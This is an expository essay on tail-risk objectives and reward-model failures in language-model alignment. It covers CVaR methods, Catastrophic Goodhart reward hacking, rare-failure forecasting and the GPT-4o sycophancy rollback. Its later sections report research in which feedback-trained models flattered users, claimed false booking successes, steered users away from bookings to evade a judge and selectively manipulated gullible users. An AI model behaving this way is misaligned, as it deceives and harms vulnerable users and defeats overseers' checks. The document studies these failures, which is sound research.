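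The second test used HalfCheetah, a standard simulation in which a program learns to make a two-legged robot run forward. The run lasted 10 million time steps, in episodes of 1,000, and used 10,000 preferences, or one for every 1,000 steps. Because the robot's movements are continuous, Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact calculations with linear approximations fitted by gradient descent, so the test evaluated a simplified variant of the algorithm in the theorems.

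In HalfCheetah, the simulator's total reward determined which episode won each comparison, with no human judgments involved. Zhao and colleagues motivate their work with healthcare, driving and harmful text, but neither test used data from those fields. The results support the claim that an algorithm can optimize for a tail objective from comparisons of whole episodes alone. They can't show whether human comparisons contain enough information about severe harm, because the simulated preferences were based on the true total.

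### Risk measures for every token

A language model produces its response one token at a time, so a developer can treat each token as a step and apply a nested measure to the response. In plain text generation, the measure covers only the model's choice of tokens, whereas in a treatment or a drive it covers the uncertain outcome of each action.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, propose a method of this kind called Ra-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(u)$, where

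$$u = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the reference policy, and the rejected one less likely. Ra-DPO replaces $u$ with $u - \delta$, where $\delta = \beta D(y_l) - \beta D(y_w)$ and

$$D(y) = \sum_t \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(z \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

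At each position $t$ in the response, the formula compares the two models' probabilities for the tokens $z$ that the reference policy might produce next. If $\Phi$ were the mean, $D$ would be the sum of the KL divergences at all positions, which the earlier method TDPO uses. Ra-DPO instead uses CVaR or the entropic measure for $\Phi$.

The new term discourages the model from moving away from the reference policy along the rejected response. In the first version, it also encourages the model to move away along the preferred response. To make training more stable, Zhang and colleagues propose a second version that removes this incentive by treating $D(y_w)$ as a constant during each update.

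The risk measure in this loss acts on the ratio of two probabilities and includes no measure of harm. Suppose the reference policy gives a lethal drug dose a probability of 0.1% at some point in a response. If the trained model keeps that probability, the log ratio is zero. If training makes the dose 100 times less likely, the log ratio rises to 4.6, which counts as drift. Ra-DPO can still learn from the comparisons to avoid the dose, as ordinary DPO can.

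Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. They measured how far each trained model drifted from the reference policy and how often its implied rewards agreed with people's choices. Models trained with Ra-DPO usually drifted less than those trained with TDPO, with equal or better agreement.

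The tests also included AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to general instructions. After a correction for answer length, the second version of Ra-DPO won 55.7% of its comparisons, the two versions of TDPO won 53.0% and 52.2%, and DPO won 44.7%, each plus or minus about half a point. These are good results for general quality, but the main tests did not measure harmful responses, so they provide no evidence that Ra-DPO makes rare harm less frequent.

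The same group's later method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), addresses harm more directly by separating helpfulness (a reward) from harm (a cost) and applying a nested risk measure to both. At each token, RSA looks for the policy with the highest risk-adjusted reward among those whose estimated cost stays under a limit. In practice, it trains for reward first and then adjusts the result for safety. Zhang and colleagues report that in tests that included multi-turn conversations and sets of harmful prompts, RSA greatly reduced rare, severely harmful responses while remaining helpful.

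RSA can therefore limit harm as well as drift, if the cost reflects the harm. Acting on tokens could be useful where a single token determines whether a response is harmful, as when a model writes 500 milligrams instead of 50. But RSA defines the cost for a complete response and assumes that this total can be divided among tokens. The nested measure is also stricter on a long response than on a short one at the same setting, as it was in the ten-step episode.

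### Samuelson's colleague and the single bet

People often defend tail objectives by saying that an average is a good guide only for someone who can repeat a gamble. The economist Paul Samuelson examined this idea in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

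The package of 100 tosses wins $5,000 on average and loses money only about once in 2,300 times. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser would still decline it if he would decline a single bet at every level of wealth that the series might lead to. He would decline the last toss, so he should treat the 99th as the last and decline that too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first. The package commits him to all 100 tosses, which can't be better for him than being free to stop.

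The law of large numbers doesn't justify the colleague's choice. It implies that his average result per bet will probably be close to $50, but his total becomes less certain as the bets accumulate. The standard deviation of the total is $150 for one bet and $1,500 for 100, and the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson added that insurers reduce risk by dividing it among many people, and that taking on more bets doesn't reduce it.

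The theorem counts against the claim that averages work only for repeated gambles. Under expected utility theory, repetition alone doesn't make a bad bet good, and being offered a bet only once is no reason to reject it. The theory accounts for the colleague's reluctance to take the single bet through his utility function, in which losing $100 can matter more than gaining $200.

### Gambles that compound

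The physicist Ole Peters raises a different objection to averages in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). A process is *ergodic* if the average over many parallel copies equals the average of one copy over a long time. Peters argues that economics relies on the average over copies in cases where a person experiences only the average over time.

Peters's main example is a gamble that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 131 times the starting amount. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player has about half a percent of the starting amount left after 100 rounds. Only about 14% of players end up ahead, and a few enormous fortunes produce the high average. Peters recommends maximising the long-run growth rate, which in this gamble means maximising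 the average logarithm of wealth.

Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang (2020) replied in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. Its axioms concern a single choice, and it averages utility, which need not be proportional to money. Someone with logarithmic utility would decline even one round of Peters's gamble, because the average change in log wealth is

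$$\tfrac12\ln 1.5 + \tfrac12\ln 0.6 \approx -0.053.$$

Samuelson had also argued in 1971 against telling every investor to maximise growth. A strategy that almost certainly ends up ahead can still be worse for someone with a different utility function, because the rare cases where it falls behind may matter more to them.

Peters's argument concerns a player who faces the gamble repeatedly, with each result multiplying the last, so it fits poorly with a one-off episode such as a patient's single course of treatment. It is more relevant within a long episode. If software agents have a one-in-10,000 chance of an irreversible error at every step, only about 37% of them will complete 10,000 steps. A developer who averaged the rewards of the steps that agents took would find one error in 10,000 steps and might think the system reliable. Judging whole episodes corrects this, because the total for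 a failed episode reflects the work the agent did not finish.

If applied literally to catastrophe, the growth rule forbids any chance of total ruin, however small the chance or large the benefit, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The worst-possible-total measure has the same problem.

### One patient and a million patients

Policies A and B show what repetition does change. A earns 1.00 in every episode. B earns 1.02, except in one episode in 10,000, when a disaster brings the reward to −100. Suppose a developer treats a million patients whose results are independent. The table compares one patient's result under B with the developer's average over all of them.

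| Under policy B | One patient | Average over a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of disasters | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Likely result | 1.02, rarely −100 | 1.010, give or take 0.001 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 0.919 | 1.008 |
| Policy that CVaR at 0.1 selects | A | B |

The developer is almost sure to do better with B, because B's average would fall below A's only if at least 198 patients had disasters instead of the expected 100. A developer who applied CVaR to its own average result would therefore treat each patient almost as a risk-neutral developer would. Repetition makes the developer's average predictable, but it also makes it nearly certain that about 100 patients will suffer a disaster. A patient can't spread a fatal loss among other people the way the developer can spread a financial loss among its shareholders.

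A developer's caution about its own results therefore doesn't justify applying CVaR to single episodes. The justification has to come from concern for each patient. A defender of expected utility can reply that if the scores are the patients' own utilities and every patient faces the same odds, each would choose B before treatment, even though each is treated only once. Imposing A would lower every patient's expected utility by about 0.01. Someone who still prefers A could follow Buchak and argue that a rational patient may give the worst case more weight than its utility and probability imply.

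The reply fails when patients face different odds. If the disasters happen only to people with a certain allergy, those people would choose A and everyone else would choose B. Asking what each patient would choose then gives no single answer, so the developer has to decide how much benefit to the majority can justify the harm to the minority.

The million episodes may not be independent either, since the same trained model produces all of them. Suppose B never fails by chance but has a one-in-10,000 probability of containing a hidden flaw that harms every patient. Each patient's risk and the mean are the same as before. But the developer's average is now either 1.02 or −100, like a single patient's result, and its CVaR at 0.1 falls from 1.008 to 0.919. Treating more patients does not spread this risk, so the developer faces a one-off gamble too.

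## Whether a training run can measure the tail

The comparison of policies A and B has so far taken B's disaster rate as given, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from scored episodes.

### How often a rare harm appears in training

Suppose each round of training uses a batch of 512 episodes and α is 0.2. The tail is then the 102 lowest-scoring episodes. But a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 episodes appears in only about one batch in 20. In the other 19, the tail contains rude, clumsy or unhelpful outputs, and the policy learns to avoid those.

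For policy B, a batch without a disaster gives a CVaR estimate of 1.02, which is above A's 1.00. A batch with one disaster gives about 0.03. Neither estimate matches the true value of 0.97. About 95% of batches therefore rank B above A, although A has the higher CVaR.

A run of 200 rounds would include about ten disasters. But the policy changes after every round, so those ten don't measure the disaster rate of the final policy.

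### What a clean test can prove

A developer can also stop training and test the finished model. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten thousand clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below one in 3,300. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 4.7 million trials. (The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove a driverless car safe by counting miles.)

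A model has to be much safer than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it gets through 3 million trials without failing only 5% of the time. At one in ten million, it does so 74% of the time.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, a test of 3 million outputs produces 3,000 false alarms for people to check. A developer who retrains the model has to repeat the test or argue that the change didn't matter.

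### Why a smaller α makes the estimate noisier

CVaR at level α uses only about $\alpha n$ of the $n$ episodes in a sample, so less data contributes to the estimate as α shrinks. The threshold formula that Liu and colleagues use shows the effect on the noise. It multiplies the average shortfall below the threshold η by 1/α, and this multiplies the sampling error too. For a fixed threshold, the standard error is

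$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sd}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]}{\sqrt n},$$

where sd is the standard deviation. The table applies this to a batch of 512 episodes, first for bell-shaped rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and then for policy B.

| Level α | Episodes in the tail | Standard error, bell-shaped rewards | Standard error, policy B | True difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
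| 1 (the mean) | 512 | 0.04 | 0.04 | B ahead by 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 102 | 0.07 | 0.22 | A ahead by 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | A ahead by 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.20 | 4.5 | A ahead by 0.99 |

With bell-shaped rewards, the noise grows slowly because outcomes in the tail are fairly similar. With policy B, it grows in proportion to 1/α.

B's disadvantage also grows as α shrinks, so a strict α may still be usable. To reduce the standard error to half the difference between the policies, a developer needs about 110,000 episodes at α = 0.2, 62,000 at 0.1 and 42,000 at 0.01, which is about the same as for the mean. No choice of α brings the number below 40,000, because all these estimates depend on the same few disasters. At 512 episodes a round, collecting 40,000 takes about 78 rounds, and the policy keeps changing during that time.

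### A tail ranked by a fallible scorer

These calculations assume that every episode has the right score, but a learned scorer's mistakes also affect which episodes enter the tail.

Suppose the episodes' true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The truly worst fifth of episodes has an average quality of −1.40. The lowest-scoring fifth has an average score of −1.98 but an average true quality of only −0.99, because many of its episodes scored low through the scorer's error. Training on the lowest-scoring fifth therefore corrects some outputs that were acceptable.

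If the scorer mistakes a lethal drug dose for an ordinary one, that response stays out of the measured tail, however many episodes the developer collects and however small α is. Such mistakes are most likely with rare harm, because the scorer has had few examples of it to learn from.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A scorer can also give a response far too much reward. Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

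They write the learned or *proxy* reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the scorer's error. What matters is whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

If the error makes the reference policy's proxy rewards heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, pick a very high reward $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. Those responses then add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward, at a KL cost of about

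$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(U>t)}.$$

As $t$ rises, the policy needs the extreme responses less often. With a heavy tail, this decrease outweighs the increase in the logarithm. The table uses $c = 10$ and a reference policy that scores above $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt t}$.

| Reward $t$ | Reference probability of exceeding it | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
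|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $e^{-100}$ | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 million | $e^{-1000}$ | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | $e^{-10000}$ | 1 in 10 million | about 10 | 0.001 |

In the last row, all but one response in 10 million come from essentially the same distribution as before. If the true value has light tails, its average hardly changes, even though the average proxy reward rises by 10 points. This doesn't work with a bell-shaped error, because the probability of exceeding $t$ is then roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. The KL divergence needed for the same 10-point rise is about $5t$, so it grows as the rewards become more extreme.

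Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit. But they think real reward models violate the independence condition, and they show that a weaker condition isn't enough. For example, if the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large errors that average out to zero on mediocre ones, the highest scores go to mediocre responses, and selecting for high scores yields no true value in the limit.

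"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. The tests scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and, for Starling, another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly bell-shaped, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. The paper also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The paper's theorem describes the opposite pattern, in which a policy gains a large average reward with a small KL divergence.

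The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to end up at a large KL divergence than at one near zero. The probabilities in the table suggest another obstacle. An algorithm that learns from sampled responses would never happen to draw one with a probability of $e^{-100}$, so it would have to reach such responses gradually or search for them deliberately. A bounded reward, such as the right-or-wrong reward used for mathematics, rules the problem out.

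Bounding a reward can create a different problem by making an agent insensitive to extreme outcomes, such as huge gains and losses in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent. If a developer clipped rewards to between −5 and 5, policy B's disaster would score −5 instead of −100. Capping only high rewards would leave that score at −100.

### Errors at the top and harm at the bottom

"Catastrophic" here describes a failure of training. In the theorem, the average true value ends up no higher than the reference policy's. This isn't necessarily a disaster for users, because the overrated responses might be gibberish rather than dangerous.

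A tail objective such as CVaR resists this failure because it ignores how far the best outcomes rise above the threshold. A policy therefore gains almost nothing from an enormous reward on one response in 100,000. CVaR is vulnerable when the scorer rates harmful responses highly, for example when it scores a lethal dose as if it were an ordinary one.

### Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with the *Rényi divergence*. (This is a different group from the one that developed Ra-DPO.) For an order $a$ greater than 1, the divergence is

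$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{a}\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a very large ratio adds little if the response is rare. The Rényi divergence raises the ratio to a power, averages the results, and then takes the logarithm, so one very large ratio can dominate. For the three policies in the table above, KL falls from 0.09 to 0.001, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from about 86 to nearly 10,000.

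Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise above the reference policy's. The increase is at most

$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_a + K\big]^{1/\theta} + 2\Big),$$

where $K$ depends on $a$ and θ. The proof assumes that the reference policy's rewards are *sub-Weibull*, which means that the probability of a deviation larger than $t$ from their mean is at most $2e^{-(t/C)^\theta}$. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails like the one in the table, but no value allows tails that fall as a power of $t$, as those of many financial returns do.

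The bound is also loose, since it permits an increase of at least $2C$ even when the two policies are identical. More importantly, it limits the proxy reward and doesn't guarantee any true value.

One set of experiments used GRPO and a small reward model to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rewards were raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs, to make them heavy-tailed. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results on 128 held-out prompts. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which the policy attacked the reward model with strings of tokens, gave a similar pattern.

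These results support the theory's account of heavy-tailed rewards, but they don't show that ordinary reward models have such tails. Part of the Rényi penalty's benefit may also come from its being stricter, because all the penalties had the same strength, $\beta = 1$, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for orders above 1. The experiments measured general reward and did not count harmful responses.

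### Sampling hard cases on purpose

One way to address the shortage of disasters is to sample more episodes under difficult conditions. CeSoR, a method published by Greenberg and colleagues in 2022, does this and corrects for it with *importance weights*. Each weight is the episode's natural probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. Chaudhary and colleagues took their gradual schedule for α from CeSoR.

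Suppose B's disaster happens only when someone asks about a particular combination of drugs, as one request in 10,000 does. A developer could make this question one in ten of the training prompts and multiply its contribution by 0.001, so that the estimate still applies to the natural distribution of requests. A batch of 512 would then contain about 51 disasters. The noise in B's estimated shortfall would fall by a factor of about 33, so the developer would need roughly a thousandth as many episodes for the same precision.

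RA-RLHF adopted the schedule but not this sampling scheme. Its Wikipedia experiment used a training set that was 30% toxic and did not weight the examples to match the natural share of toxic text. Training on extra hard cases without weights can be sensible, but it changes the objective. In the drug example, the disaster would count about 1,000 times as much as its natural frequency implies, which is another way of choosing how cautious to be.

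Oversampling requires the developer to know which conditions are dangerous and how common they are. If the harm can occur by chance on any prompt, selecting prompts doesn't make it more frequent. The developer would have to change how the policy samples its responses, then correct the estimate for that change too.

A developer can also find failures without knowing in advance where the danger lies, by having an algorithm or a person search for adversarial prompts, which make the model misbehave. Training can use whatever the search finds, but the search doesn't show how often users would meet the same failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find behaviours too rare ever to matter, and can miss others because it gets stuck or is directed at the wrong place.

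### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues instead try to predict rare failures from a test in which none occur. A single response only shows whether the model misbehaved that time. The probability that a query produces the bad behaviour tells a developer more, because it can be 1 in 10,000 for one query and 1 in a billion for another even if both produce a refusal when tested. When the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, a developer can compute this probability directly from the model, without sampling thousands of responses.

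They measure it for each test query and convert it into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

*Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

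Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have a probability of at least one in a million, and the highest has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\log p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, for a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps falling by that factor with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

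In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. They predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries.

| Measure | Extreme-value forecast | Simpler log-normal forecast |
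|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of dangerous queries, in powers of ten | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |

About 72% of the worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was larger than a factor of ten because some forecasts were far off. Among forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a test of 900, 86% came within a factor of ten. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for keywords that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly predicted when some query would succeed more than half the time.

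These forecasts are much more informative than the 3/n rule, which after 1,000 clean trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But they assume that the unseen tail continues the pattern of the ten highest scores. A failure with a separate cause, such as a hidden trigger phrase, would leave no sign in the other queries. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and used the same kind of queries throughout, whereas real attackers adapt. Their method also needs a description of the bad behaviour in advance, and it forecasts how often the behaviour will occur, not how much damage it will do.

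*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, forecasting the risk of unseen queries from per-query risk estimates that need less compute. If a share $s$ of queries exceeds some danger level, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds it is $1-(1-s)^n$. If $s$ is one in 100,000, that chance is about 63% over 100,000 queries.

A developer could use a forecast to judge whether a trained model needs more work, and could add the high-risk queries the forecast was based on to the next round of training.

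### Grading with the training scorer

Many published results on tail objectives, including Liu and colleagues' main results and RAD's shares of safe responses, come from automatic scorers, sometimes the same scorer used in training. These tests show that an algorithm can raise the lowest scores a particular model assigns, which is hard to do with such noisy estimates. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm reduces harm.

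Suppose a scorer detects 80% of rude answers but only 10% of wrong drug doses, and training removes 90% of the detected failures. The scorer's counts of both will fall by 90%. If training doesn't change how often the undetected failures occur, rude answers will actually fall by 72% and wrong doses by 9%.

The heavy-tail experiments by Zhang and colleagues show why a separate grader matters. Training with the KL penalty would have looked like steady progress if judged by the proxy reward alone, and only the stronger reward model revealed the decline. But that model is still an automatic grader and could miss some of the same problems as the proxy.

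Liu and colleagues also used a separate judge, Gemma 4 31B, but they left the models trained only at a mild level, such as α = 0.9, out of their main comparison with it. Gemma's ratings therefore support the claim that training made the models safer, but they don't test whether training on a small tail works better than training on something close to the average.

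## Evidence from chat assistants and agents

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. It then described how it had trained and checked the model, so outsiders can try to work out which part of the process failed.

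### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

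OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than a few testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

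After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### The average or the reward signal

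The reward seems to have been mostly at fault. The flattery showed up in the model's general behaviour within days, so it wasn't a rare, severe failure hidden by thousands of good answers. CVaR would probably not have prevented it, because a flattering response that users like scores too well to fall in the low-reward tail.

A new signal can change which response scores higher overall. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point below a frank one on the main signal and 2 points above it on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank response leads by 0.4. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering response leads by 0.2.

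A defender of training on average reward would say that OpenAI needed a better reward, and OpenAI's explanation suggests the same. A separate limit on sycophancy could also have helped, because its penalty would have risen as the new signal pushed the model towards flattery. But a limit requires a measure of sycophancy, and OpenAI was not yet using one even to decide whether to release a model.

Averaging may have been a bigger problem in the A/B test. OpenAI judged the test by aggregate measures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such measures can rise if flattery pleases most people slightly and harms a few badly. OpenAI's two accounts contain no estimate of how many people the update harmed, so we can't tell from them how much averaging mattered.

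The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to evaluate it. The expert testers were a more independent check, and they did notice that something was off. OpenAI now says it will block a release based on such judgements even when the A/B results look good.

### A model that singles out gullible users

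Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training on thumbs ratings could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. KTO learns from ratings of single responses, without needing comparisons between them.

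The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the first version, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit.

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users discuss a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
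| Users ask whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Users ask political questions | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

Williams and colleagues then made the first setting more realistic by splitting the users into two groups. Users whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot rewarded encouragement of their harmful plans, but users whose descriptions implied independence did not. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions no longer said that these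 users were gullible, so it could identify them by other cues.

The model's input contained cues about who was vulnerable, unlike in the cases of hidden context. The model earned the most reward by treating vulnerable people differently from others.

A tail objective applied to the same ratings could make matters worse. At the start of training, the model gives sound advice to everyone, and the gullible 2% rate it badly. If they all fall in the worst fifth of conversations, training at α = 0.2 makes them a tenth of the data instead of a fiftieth. The model is then under five times as much pressure to please them. Once it has learned to encourage their plans, their ratings rise, they leave the tail, and CVaR records an improvement. (Williams and colleagues didn't train on a tail objective, so this is a prediction.)

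The result would be different if someone other than the user scored the harm. Suppose an independent judge gives each harmful response a harm score of 10 and each sound one a score of 0. The average score is 0.2, which might fall within a limit on the average, but the average over the worst 2% of conversations is 10. A tail objective can therefore protect these users, as long as the scores don't come from the people the model is manipulating.

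### Remedies that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing publicly available safety data into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder for a judge to recognise than a lie. For example, it asked people whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

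In the conversations about personal problems, the judge removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline cases that the judge let through. Methods that penalise a response only after it crosses a harm threshold, such as rectified policy optimisation, may have the same problem. If the reward still favours responses just below the threshold, training on them can teach the model a habit that carries over to more harmful responses.

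Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were gullible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the harmful behaviour. These benchmarks use general prompts, which probably lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of conversations used in training, but usually only the developer can do that.

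Letting the model reason in writing before it answered did not improve its advice either. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although it often also showed a willingness to manipulate them.

All the users were simulated, and real people who seek help may value difficult truths more. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters if even a small group of users gives exploitable ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF produced models that misled human evaluators about whether answers were correct. But a model trained on paid annotators' judgements usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can't target individuals in the same way. The 2% result is therefore stronger evidence against using end users' ratings as a reward than against ordinary RLHF. It also concerns one user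 in 50, a much higher rate than one disaster in 10,000 episodes.

### How many users are in distress

Real vulnerable groups can be smaller than 2% and still include many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious distress. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* combined these estimates with the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reported that month.

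| Possible sign, October 2025 | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures measure users' distress, not harm done by the model. Many of these people would have been distressed without ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them. The rows can't be added up because some people show more than one sign. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms and that the estimates may change materially. Even a low false alarm rate matters with groups this small. A system that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 healthy users would flag about 0.1% of all users by mistake, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

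Estimating harm would also require knowing how often the model responds badly and how often a bad response makes things worse. For real traffic, OpenAI reports only the relative change in the first rate. After an update to GPT-5, responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards became about 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one relevant response a week, 42,000 people would still get a poor response each week in the first case and 420 in the second.

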